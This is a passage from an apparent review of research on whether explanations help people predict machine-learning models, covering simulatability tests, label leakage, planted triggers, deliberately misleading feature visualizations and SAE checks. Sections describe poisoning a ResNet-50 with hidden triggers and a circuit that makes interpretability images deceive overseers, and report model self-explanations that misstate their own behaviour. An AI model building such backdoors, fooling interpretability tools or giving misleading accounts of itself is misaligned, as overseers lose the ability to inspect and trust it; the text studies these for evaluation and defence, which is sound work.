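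Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights to a few words or attributes, and Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would flip the prediction, and Prototype shows a similar known case. Composite combines all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with the same 2,166 responses grouped first by data and then by test.

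| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold are significant at the 5% level (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, we would expect one such result on average even if no method helped, and neither gain would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. No group studied the examples twice without explanations, so practice may also account for part of any gain. But the experiment, which included 39 test sessions with 32 undergraduates, could easily have missed a useful effect, since the 95% intervals extend about 8 to 13 points either way.

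One of the failures shows that an explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict the model's answer. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that prediction. The edited sentence had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes, and the classifier rated it negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants with the edited one. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers on this item were right.

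Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions by participants. On the income data, Composite got the second-highest rating, 5.1 out of 7, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Explanations can't always be tested on separate items, since many verbal explanations apply to a single question. One model was asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, and chose "exhaustion" over "passing out" and "death". It explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. Anyone who reads this explanation can name the model's answer without seeing the question (*label leakage*), but learns little about how the model chose it. The marks in the fuzzing test had a similar effect for units,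 since a rule could find the answer from them without using the label.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a correction. They train a language model to stand in for the person and predict another model's answers from the question, the explanation or both. An explanation counts as leaking if the stand-in gets the answer right from the explanation alone. They then compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

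$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak the model's answer and raise accuracy from 70% to 98%, while the other 100 lower it from 60% to 55%. The ordinary gain is 24.7 points, all of it from the leaking explanations. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (28 − 5)/2, or 11.5 points.

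The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, the stand-in was right 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1% of the time with explanations written by people. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault, and estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on the commonsense questions and 97% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But their correction for leakage is only partial, because an explanation that merely repeats the answer still earns credit within the leaking group whenever the question alone was not enough to predict the model's answer. The score is also noisy if 97% of explanations leak, because the remaining 3% determine half of it.

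Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations followed leakage more closely than any other measure in the study and had little relation to the adjusted score. People may therefore prefer explanations that make the answer obvious, whether or not they add anything else.

### Choosing among four explained answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) gave people a photograph and four possible answers from an image classifier, each with its own explanation. It hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds or household objects. Without the explanations, participants could not have told the options apart, so the 25% accuracy expected from guessing is a reasonable baseline.

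Kim and colleagues' headline figure of 40% comes from a task in which participants tried to choose the *correct* answer. A separate task measured simulatability by asking participants to choose the answer they thought the *model* had given. The table shows the results for two kinds of heatmap.

| Photographs | Model's answer | GradCAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Right | 69.2% | 50.4% |
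| Birds | Wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | Right | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| ImageNet | Wrong | 35.6% | 34.0% |

BagNet's heatmaps are faithful by design, because the network makes a heatmap of the evidence for each class, adds up the values in each one and chooses the class with the highest total. Participants therefore only had to pick the heatmap with the most red and least blue, but they were right at most about half the time. Kim and colleagues think the four heatmaps looked too much alike. A completely faithful explanation can therefore score low on such a test because it is hard to read.

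When participants saw only one answer and its heatmap, they tended to believe the answer. With GradCAM heatmaps for bird images, they accepted 72% of the model's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones. Showing several options at once reduces this bias, which is one advantage of a forced choice over asking whether an explanation is convincing.

### From one answer to related questions

A user may want to predict a language model's answers to new questions from its explanation of an earlier answer. When asked whether it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes and explained that the sandwich contains bacon and that people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say yes about pork belly too, but it said no, so the explanation was misleading about the model even though it was factually correct.

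Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measure this with *counterfactual simulatability*. A language model writes follow-up questions for each explanation, and people decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each. They may use common knowledge to fill gaps, such as the fact that pork belly is pork. The experimenters discard questions with no implied answer and compute two scores from the rest:

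$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions where the implied answer matches the model's}}{\text{questions with an implied answer}}$$

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of these questions}$$

For the BLT explanation, the follow-up questions might be about pork belly, pepperoni pizza and cafés. The explanation implies nothing about cafés, so that question is excluded. If GPT-4 answered yes about the pizza and no about the pork belly, precision would be 50%. Generality would be low, because both remaining questions are about finding pork. Both scores are necessary because an explanation can score high on precision by implying very little.

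On yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's about 77%. Precision was about the same whether the models wrote the explanation before or after the answer. In a separate comparison, people's explanations of their own answers had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same examples.

Precision has no baseline from people who don't see the explanations, so it is hard to tell how much of an 80% score is due to them. The models in this study answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the follow-ups, someone who ignored the explanations and gave the correct answers would match the models' answers about 76% of the time.

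Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility (a correlation of 0.012), which people judged by whether an explanation was factually correct and coherent. Two people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so noisy ratings can't account for the result. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise. Precision was also unrelated to generality.

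### When there is no single answer to predict

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides an explanation into small pieces of information and checks how many appear in the model's next output. For example, if the explanation is that a summary should include the key event and any quotations, a reader can expect both in the summary of another article that contains them.

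The explanations came from GPT-4 Turbo, and people checked the outputs. The ranges in the table cover explanations written before and after the output.

| Task | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81–0.89 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.51–0.59 | 0.20–0.26 |

The explanations of medical suggestions were harder to test. GPT-4 Turbo divided only 57% of them into pieces correctly, compared with 96% for news, and only 52 of its 90 new medical questions contained all the details needed to apply the explanation. To check the scoring, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its original explanation and had it write new outputs that followed it. Precision rose to 1.00, which suggests that the medical scores were low because the model had departed from its explanations, not because the scoring was faulty.

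The high scores for news may overstate how much the explanations helped. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, so readers would expect it without an explanation. Scoring readers' predictions for the same pieces before they saw the explanation would show how much it added.

### Do models' own explanations help?

Two studies from 2026 directly measured how much explanations improve predictions, and reached quite different results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ only in age. Another language model was given the first case, the tested model's answer and the second case, and predicted the tested model's answer to the second case with and without the explanation. Five models served as predictors.

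Every model's explanations improved predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues also divide each gain by the largest gain possible. This is the earlier correction for guessing, but with a measured baseline. By this measure, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. They could not have removed every error, because models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. For one model whose explanations removed 36% of errors, the estimated maximum was 78%.

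A sensible reason for an answer may improve predictions no matter who wrote it, so a gain does not show that an explanation describes the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of errors, depending on the family, and the replacements removed 28% to 33%. The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points was statistically clear for all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some private knowledge of themselves. But the replacements still gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of that may be because different models reason alike, but much of it could come from explanations that are merely plausible.

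Explanations could also mislead the predictors. Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of predictions were wrong for all five predictors after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

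Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more right answers out of 700. Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The small gain in accuracy could be chance, so the explanations' clearest effect was to make people more confident.

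Machine judges gained much more than people in the same study, about 15 points for the stronger judge and 31 for the weaker one, averaged over the three models being explained. These figures aren't fully comparable with the human ones, since the machine judges could decline to guess and the explanations may have made them decline less often. Machine judges are also a doubtful substitute for people here, because on the questions people answered, the machine judge gave the same answer as they did only about 60% of the time.

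Hong and Roth also found that the gain depended on how the follow-up questions were written. People gained 6 points when the follow-up question included extra background facts, and lost 2 when GPT-3.5 had written it. Judging by their written reasons, people did best when an explanation gave a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

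*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trains a program to do the participants' task from the same information, and uses its accuracy only to choose which explanations to include in a human study. If the program can't learn to predict anything from an explanation, people probably can't either, but people may also fail with an explanation that the program can use.

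A model can also explain itself by proposing an edit that should change its decision, and the experimenter can test the explanation by making the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models were better at proposing such edits. One prompting method produced smaller edits that were closer to the evidence people would point to, but those edits were less faithful, meaning they changed the decision less often.

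### Right about the output, wrong about the unit

Success at predicting outputs doesn't establish what any particular unit does. Suppose people are told that an image network calls a picture a fence when its mesh channel is active. They will predict "fence" for pictures full of wire mesh, and will mostly be right. They would be right just as often if the mesh channel were the disconnected one from the earlier example and the network recognised fences through other channels. Their success supports a rule that links pictures to answers, but many different mechanisms could follow that rule. Most self-explanations don't mention units, so they can't be evidence about what units do.

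A correct description of a unit may not help anyone predict the model's outputs, and prediction tests can reveal this when matching tests miss it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with machine predictors in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected unexpected behaviours of language models and measured how often each occurred before and after an edit to the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30.

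The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour substantially. In one condition it could also look up the most active SAE units at chosen words, with their text labels. The labels did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and neither did two other tools that turn activations into text. The result held for two models being explained and for predictors from three companies.

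The labels might still be right about what activates the units. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For one of the other tools, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A predictor could therefore know that a unit responds to parameter names without knowing that those names cause the error. Other explanations are possible, including that the conversation already contained most of the useful information or that the predictor used the tools badly.

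The same kinds of tool have helped investigators find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues say the tools helped there because a trained-in behaviour often activates a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so a list of active concepts is enough to expose it. In their own cases, however, the cause was already in the prompt, and the predictor needed to know which part of the prompt mattered.

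## Do people fail the test when the explanation is wrong?

A high score is good evidence for an explanation only if wrong explanations tend to score low. The 70% pass rate for unfaithful explanations in the earlier Bayes example was an assumption. Nobody knows the true rate for real networks, because nobody knows in advance which explanations are wrong. Researchers have got around this by creating cases where they already know the answer. They have simulated an AI whose rule they wrote, planted triggers in a network, rewired a network so that its synthetic images mislead, and randomised a network's weights so that it has learned nothing. They tested people only with the simulated AI and the planted triggers.

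The control by Colin and colleagues with uninformative strong references is the closest the matching test itself comes to a wrong explanation, but uninformative is not the same as wrong. Photographs that clearly showed the wrong pattern might have pulled scores below 50%, or they might have left scores high if the wrong pattern usually occurs together with the right one.

### An AI whose rule the experimenters wrote

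Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how accurate an explanation was and measured how well people could predict an imaginary AI's decisions from it. Each item was a curve of 200 points, and its class depended on one stretch of 30 points, where a peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. The rest of the curve was a random walk with peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily spot the important stretch. A heatmap over the curve marked that stretch but did not show whether to expect a peak or a valley, so the heatmap alone could not reveal the class.

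The researchers made explanations less correct by sliding the marked region sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that mattered. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. The 200 participants were recruited online, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness. They predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback, then 20 more without it. Only the last 20 predictions counted, and accuracy from guessing would be 50%. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

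| Correctness of heatmaps | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy differed little between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. They conclude that a threshold probably lies between 70% and 100%.

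The average score for fully correct heatmaps doesn't show the split between participants. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others scored near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. The spread of scores in those two groups is close to the 11 points expected from guessing alone.

If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, none of the 98 people given the two worst kinds of explanation passed, but only 45% of those given fully correct explanations did. A pass here is therefore strong evidence that the explanation is right, and a failure is weak evidence that it is wrong, which is the reverse of the Bayes example.

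This is encouraging for tests of prediction, but the wrong heatmaps marked a random part of the curve that had nothing to do with the class, so they could not lead anyone to the right answer. Other wrong explanations can lead to many right answers, such as "dogs" for a unit that responds to fur. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so Baer and colleagues can't tell whether the bad heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the part that mattered.

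Many of the people who predicted well could not state the rule. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Wrong patterns named across the experiment included the curve's overall trend and its variability. Naming the right pattern was a better sign of a high score, since 12 of the 14 people who named it were high scorers. With 85% correct heatmaps, only 8 of the 17 people who named it reached 16 right answers.

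Some of the nine may have known more than they could write down, since an abstract shape in a curve is hard to describe. Others may have learned to use the heatmap without an accurate idea of the AI's rule. Baer and colleagues could not tell these possibilities apart with one open question. Either way, a researcher who relied on the high scorers to describe the rule would often have got a wrong description, even though the explanation was perfect.

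People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to the explanation's quality. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 70% and 55% correctness, where accuracy was close to chance, 40% and 37% still agreed.

Baer and colleagues found three earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately gave wrong explanations to people classifying birds, recognising architectural styles or solving logic puzzles. People performed worse in these experiments too. But the researchers measured how well people did the task with an AI's help, so the wrong explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI rather than how well they understood it.

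### Triggers planted in a network

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by training it further on data in which a few images had both a trigger and a false label. Afterwards, for example, a fork in a photograph often made the network classify the image as a cicada. Four of the triggers were small patches pasted into the image, four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jellybeans or wood grain, and four were everyday objects like the fork. The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43%.

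They then used nine methods to generate images that push the network towards each false answer, hoping the images would reveal the trigger. People saw ten images for each trigger and chose which of eight options the images resembled, so nominal chance was 12.5%. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 saw the images from all nine methods together.

The table includes the best and worst methods. Two rows cover versions of the synthetic images used in matching tests, one drawn by a small network and the other built from waves (a Fourier representation). Each score in the patch, style and object columns is the average of the published scores for four triggers.

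| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Adversarial images from an adjusted image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Synthetic images drawn by a small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR, a method for detecting triggers | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Synthetic images built from waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |

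No method reliably revealed the styles. The best single method reached 47%, and seeing all the methods at once did not help significantly more. People did no better than guessing with the wave-based images, whether these showed the output unit for the false answer (the version in the table) or units inside the network.

Casper and colleagues describe TABOR's images as essentially noise, but in the styles test 45% of people correctly picked the jellybeans from those images, and 32% picked the elephant skin. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than like the wrong ones. A chance resemblance to a wrong option could also lower a method's score. Only 1% of people picked the fork from TABOR's images, far fewer than guessing would produce.

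A useless explanation may therefore score far from chance on a particular question. Accidental resemblances average out if the test asks about more triggers or changes the wrong options. Adding participants doesn't average them out, because everyone sees the same images and options and tends to make the same choice. The same applies to a matching test that shows dozens of participants the same pair of queries for a unit.

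A low score in this experiment doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. The network's cicada output still depends mostly on the appearance of cicadas, so a synthetic image full of insect wings could explain that output well and still fail because it shows no fork. The survey measured whether a method exposes one cause that the researchers already knew about. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find.

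### Synthetic images that mislead on purpose

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that a unit's synthetic image has nothing to do with what the unit detects in photographs. Suppose that one unit responds to feathers with activation $F$ and another to donuts with activation $D$. The researchers add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and then combine the three:

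$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than either activation ever gets, for example 100. For a photograph of feathers with $F = 8$ and $D = 1$, the classifier outputs 1, so $B$ is 0, $C$ is 8 and the new unit $A$ has an activation of 8. During the optimisation of a synthetic image, the classifier outputs 0, so $C$ is 0 and $A$ equals $D$. The optimisation therefore produces an image of a donut, even though $A$ acts as a feather unit on photographs.

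Geirhos and colleagues applied this circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1. They could swap the units' images or, in a variant, replace a unit's image with the Mona Lisa. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier was right 99.5% of the time.

A second method needs no classifier. It relies on synthetic images exciting a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added filters with a threshold that no photograph reaches, so the filters are inactive in normal use and take over only when an optimisation pushes the activation past the threshold. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly the same synthetic image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

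Nobody has run a matching test on these networks, but one would probably detect the deception. The altered units respond to photographs almost exactly as before, so the queries and the right answers would hardly change. People shown synthetic donuts as references would have no reason to choose a feather over the other query, so they would guess or use the process of elimination.

A small change to the second method would let people pass the test with a wrong explanation. Geirhos and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold to, say, the 95th percentile of activations would make the extra filters respond to the top photographs too. Those photographs would then no longer show what the unit usually detects. People would still pass, because the references and queries both come from the top of the ranking and the references would still predict the queries. But the explanation would be wrong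 about the other 95% of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite Nanfack and colleagues (2024) on altering which photographs rank highest.

Deliberate tampering is rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered Inception V1. They made synthetic images for the output units of ten classes and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the activations for synthetic images and photographs of the same class were no more similar than those for photographs of different classes. The similarity rose only in later layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images don't explain how the network processes photographs, and suggest that this may be why people do better with photographs as references.

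The conclusion seems too strong. A caricature differs from a photograph in nearly every detail, yet it can help someone pick out the right face. People shown synthetic reference images scored well above chance in the laboratory, so the images must carry some information about how units respond to photographs. The check also covered only output units, but most of the channels in the laboratory experiments were inside the network.

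### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether a better kind of synthetic image could provide a guarantee. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that assigns an activation to every possible image. A person receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the activations themselves, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The person may use any method to predict the activation for other images.

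Always predicting the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ limits the error to half the range. The theorem is that no method can guarantee anything better, even for someone who knows that the function is a neural network. For almost any unit there is another possible unit with the same two extreme images and the same two activations, for which the person's largest error is at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

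The proof uses two functions of inputs arranged along a line, from least to most activating. The first function stays at its minimum until halfway, then climbs steadily to its maximum. The second starts climbing immediately, reaches its maximum halfway and stays there. They have identical extremes, but at the halfway point the first is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum. Any prediction for that point must therefore be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. For the same reason, nobody can be sure from the extremes alone whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

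Guarantees are possible only with much stronger knowledge of the function, for example that it is constant or is a straight line with a single input. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change also helps determine which extreme the activation is closer to, but only if the limit is low. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the result also applies when several top photographs replace the single synthetic image, since two simple functions can share their top ten inputs and still behave very differently on other inputs.

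This seems to conflict with people's scores in matching tests, because choosing the more strongly activating query is close to saying which extreme each query is nearer to. Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why both results can hold. First, the matching test is easier because its queries come from the far ends of the ranking, not from random images. Second, the theorem is about what can be guaranteed. A person's way of reading the images may suit a particular unit, but for every such unit there is another that would mislead the same person, who has no known way of telling in advance which of the two the network contains.

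We don't know how often training produces the misleading kind. The functions in the proof are simple enough for a network to learn, but the theorem covers every possible arrangement of pixels, and the person's worst error may fall on an image that no camera would take. High matching scores are therefore evidence that trained units tend to be well behaved, at least near the extremes. They are not evidence about the middle, because queries close to the two ends of the line in the proof would have the same right answer for both functions, and a matching test could not tell the functions apart.

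The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues found some support for this in 84 units of Inception V1. They started the optimisation from top photographs and measured how sharply its direction turned in the first steps. People tended to have lower matching scores for units where it turned more (a rank correlation of −0.36). The correlation was weaker over the whole optimisation, and a second measure of simplicity was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.02).

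### Networks that have learned nothing

Part of the truth is also known for a network with random weights, because training did not produce whatever its units respond to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and with the model as it was before training. As another control, they kept the trained weights but replaced every input word with fresh noise.

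A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the fuzzing test instead of people, using labels it had written for 100 units from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored clearly lower, which agrees with what *Towards Monosemanticity* reported for a one-layer model.

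The near-chance result on the noise control suggests that the labels for the random networks contained real information. Chen found that a simple rule can score well on fuzzing from the marks alone, which is a possible objection to this comparison, but a judge that relied on the marks should probably have beaten chance on the noise control too.

That fits a reply which Heap and colleagues themselves discuss, that the SAEs may be faithfully describing structure in the text. Most words are rare, so text is already a sparse mixture of many things before any network processes it. If a few active causes $z$ combine into an input $x = Dz$, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

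$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is a mixture of the same few causes in different directions. An SAE can find those directions whether $W$ is trained or random. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial networks that random layers with nonlinear steps may preserve this structure or even sharpen it, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

The units' behavior supports the reply. Units in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. If a unit in a random network fires only on the word "span", then the label "the word span" is correct, and a judge who uses it to predict the unit's activity should pass. But passing would not show that the network had learned the concept or uses it.

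Random weights in the SAE raise a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which parts stay frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only 3% to 8% worse at detecting concepts with sets of five units. A version whose output directions could move slightly from their random starting points rebuilt the network's activations about as well as a fully trained SAE. These results are not matching scores, but they are a reason not to treat good performance on standard measures as proof that an SAE has found the network's own features.

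### Wrong explanations that people have yet to see

No human matching study has used the altered networks of Geirhos and colleagues or a randomised language model. Giving people the intruder test on a randomised model could show whether they find its units as easy to follow as a trained model's, as the machine judges did.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns explanations that are nearly right. Nobody has shown participants references that suggest "dogs" for a unit that responds to fur, or "husky" for one that responds to all dogs, and counted how often they still choose correctly. Nobody has tested explanations that are right about the strongest activations but wrong about the rest, either. These are the mistakes that researchers are most likely to make and that are most likely to pass the test.

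An experimenter could start by giving people the references of a different unit. With a random unit, the score would show how well people can do using only the queries and the weak references. With a closely related unit, which EleutherAI's comparison of directions can find automatically, the score would show how often people pass when the references are only nearly right. If people scored 80% with a unit's own references and 75% with the related unit's, the 80% would be weak evidence that they had identified what this unit responds to.

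## Does a successful match show what makes a unit fire, or what the unit does?

An ordinary matching test changes neither the pictures nor the unit, so it doesn't test what makes the unit fire or what the unit does in the network. An experimenter can test the first by changing the picture and measuring the unit, and the second by changing the unit and measuring the network's output.

### Covering part of a picture

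In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues ran a two-choice test in which they altered the input image. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square filled with the average colour of the pixels it covered. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. People saw nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and chose the copy they thought activated it more. For the mesh channel and a photograph of a garden, one square might cover the fence and the other a patch of lawn, and the right answer would be the copy with the visible fence.

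The experiment partly tested the claim that a synthetic image contains only what excites a unit. If that claim is true, synthetic images should help people more than photographs do on this task, even though they helped less in ordinary matching.

Five groups of 50 crowd workers answered trials on 18 channels. As references, one group saw synthetic images, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture, and one saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references. People were right 60% of the time without references and 66% to 68% with references of any kind. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers took the test to estimate the best score a person could reach, and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd.

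Under the earlier correction for guessing, with a 60% baseline, the references removed 15% to 20% of the errors people would otherwise have made. Photographs removed 84% in the original matching test, although people there also had weak references to help them. Recognising another picture that activates a channel is evidently quite different from knowing which part of the picture matters.

The 60% baseline can't come from eliminating options with weak references, since there were none. It must come from the queries themselves, and Zimmermann and colleagues tried four simple rules that use nothing else:

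- The centre rule picks the copy whose square is further from the middle of the picture.
- The object rule picks the copy that hides less of the main object. Three of the researchers judged this by eye, and coin flips replaced their answers on the third of trials where they were unsure.
- The variance rule picks the copy whose square hides the more uniform area, such as blue sky.
- The saliency rule uses a program that predicts where people look, and picks the copy that hides the less eye-catching area.

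The object and variance rules both scored about 63%, only a few points below people with references. People's choices agreed most with the saliency rule. Many people may therefore have been judging what stands out in the photograph.

Accuracy varied widely between channels. A few were easy, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, while people scored clearly below 50% on another. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some trials were hard because neither square affected it much.

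Even a perfect score could show only where the cause is, not which property of that area the channel responds to, because a square over the fence hides both the mesh and its fine edges. To tell which of these is the cause, the experimenter would still need the blurred fence or the gravel.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with a newer kind of synthetic image. Any picture is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and adjusts only the phases, which prevents the optimisation from filling the image with fine noise. They tested 174 people on three networks. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than people who saw the older images by Olah and colleagues.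 The older images gave no significant advantage over seeing none.

Better synthetic images can therefore help people predict the effect of an intervention. But Fel and colleagues used output units, each of which stands for a class such as "white shark". Someone who recognises a shark in the synthetic image can guess that the shark should stay visible. An unnamed pattern in the middle of a network is harder to work out, so the benefit may not carry over to inner channels.

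### Switching a unit off and turning it up

*Ablation* tests use by removing a unit's contribution. For the mesh channel, the experimenter first runs the network on photographs of fences and records the probability it assigns to the class "fence". The experimenter then runs the same photographs again, but replaces the channel's activations with zeros before the next layer receives them. The effect is the difference:

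$$\text{effect} = P(\text{fence} \mid x) - P(\text{fence} \mid x,\; a := 0)$$

Photographs of other things serve as a control, because a general loss of accuracy would not be evidence that the unit has a special role in recognising fences. Experimenters also replace the unit's activation with its average or with its activation on a different input, instead of setting it to zero.

*Steering* turns the unit up instead. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe the procedure for SAE units in a language model. The experimenter stops the model at one layer, and the SAE converts that layer's activations into a list with one entry per unit. The experimenter raises the entry for unit $i$:

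$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s \cdot a_{\max}$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the largest activation on the list and $s$ sets the strength. The SAE converts the edited list back into activations for the layer, and the model continues from there.

One of their units promotes the word "hair". With a push of suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Another unit fires on the word "primary", so people could probably match its top passages easily. A moderate push on this unit had no recognisable effect on the text, but a stronger one made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if finishing the phrase "primary school". The label "the word primary" correctly describes when the unit fires, but the unit does not make the model write "primary".

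To find out how common this is, Arad and colleagues scored 100 random units from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each unit, they listed the 20 tokens that its output direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the unit's top-activating tokens that are on the list. The output score measures how much strong steering raises the probability of a token on the list. Few units scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, units tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. About 60% of units had output scores below 0.01.

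A unit with a low input score fires on different words from those it promotes, but people might still pass a matching test on it, because the words it fires on may share an obvious pattern. The output scores are more relevant here because they suggest that many units with clear activating examples do little of what those examples would lead people to expect.

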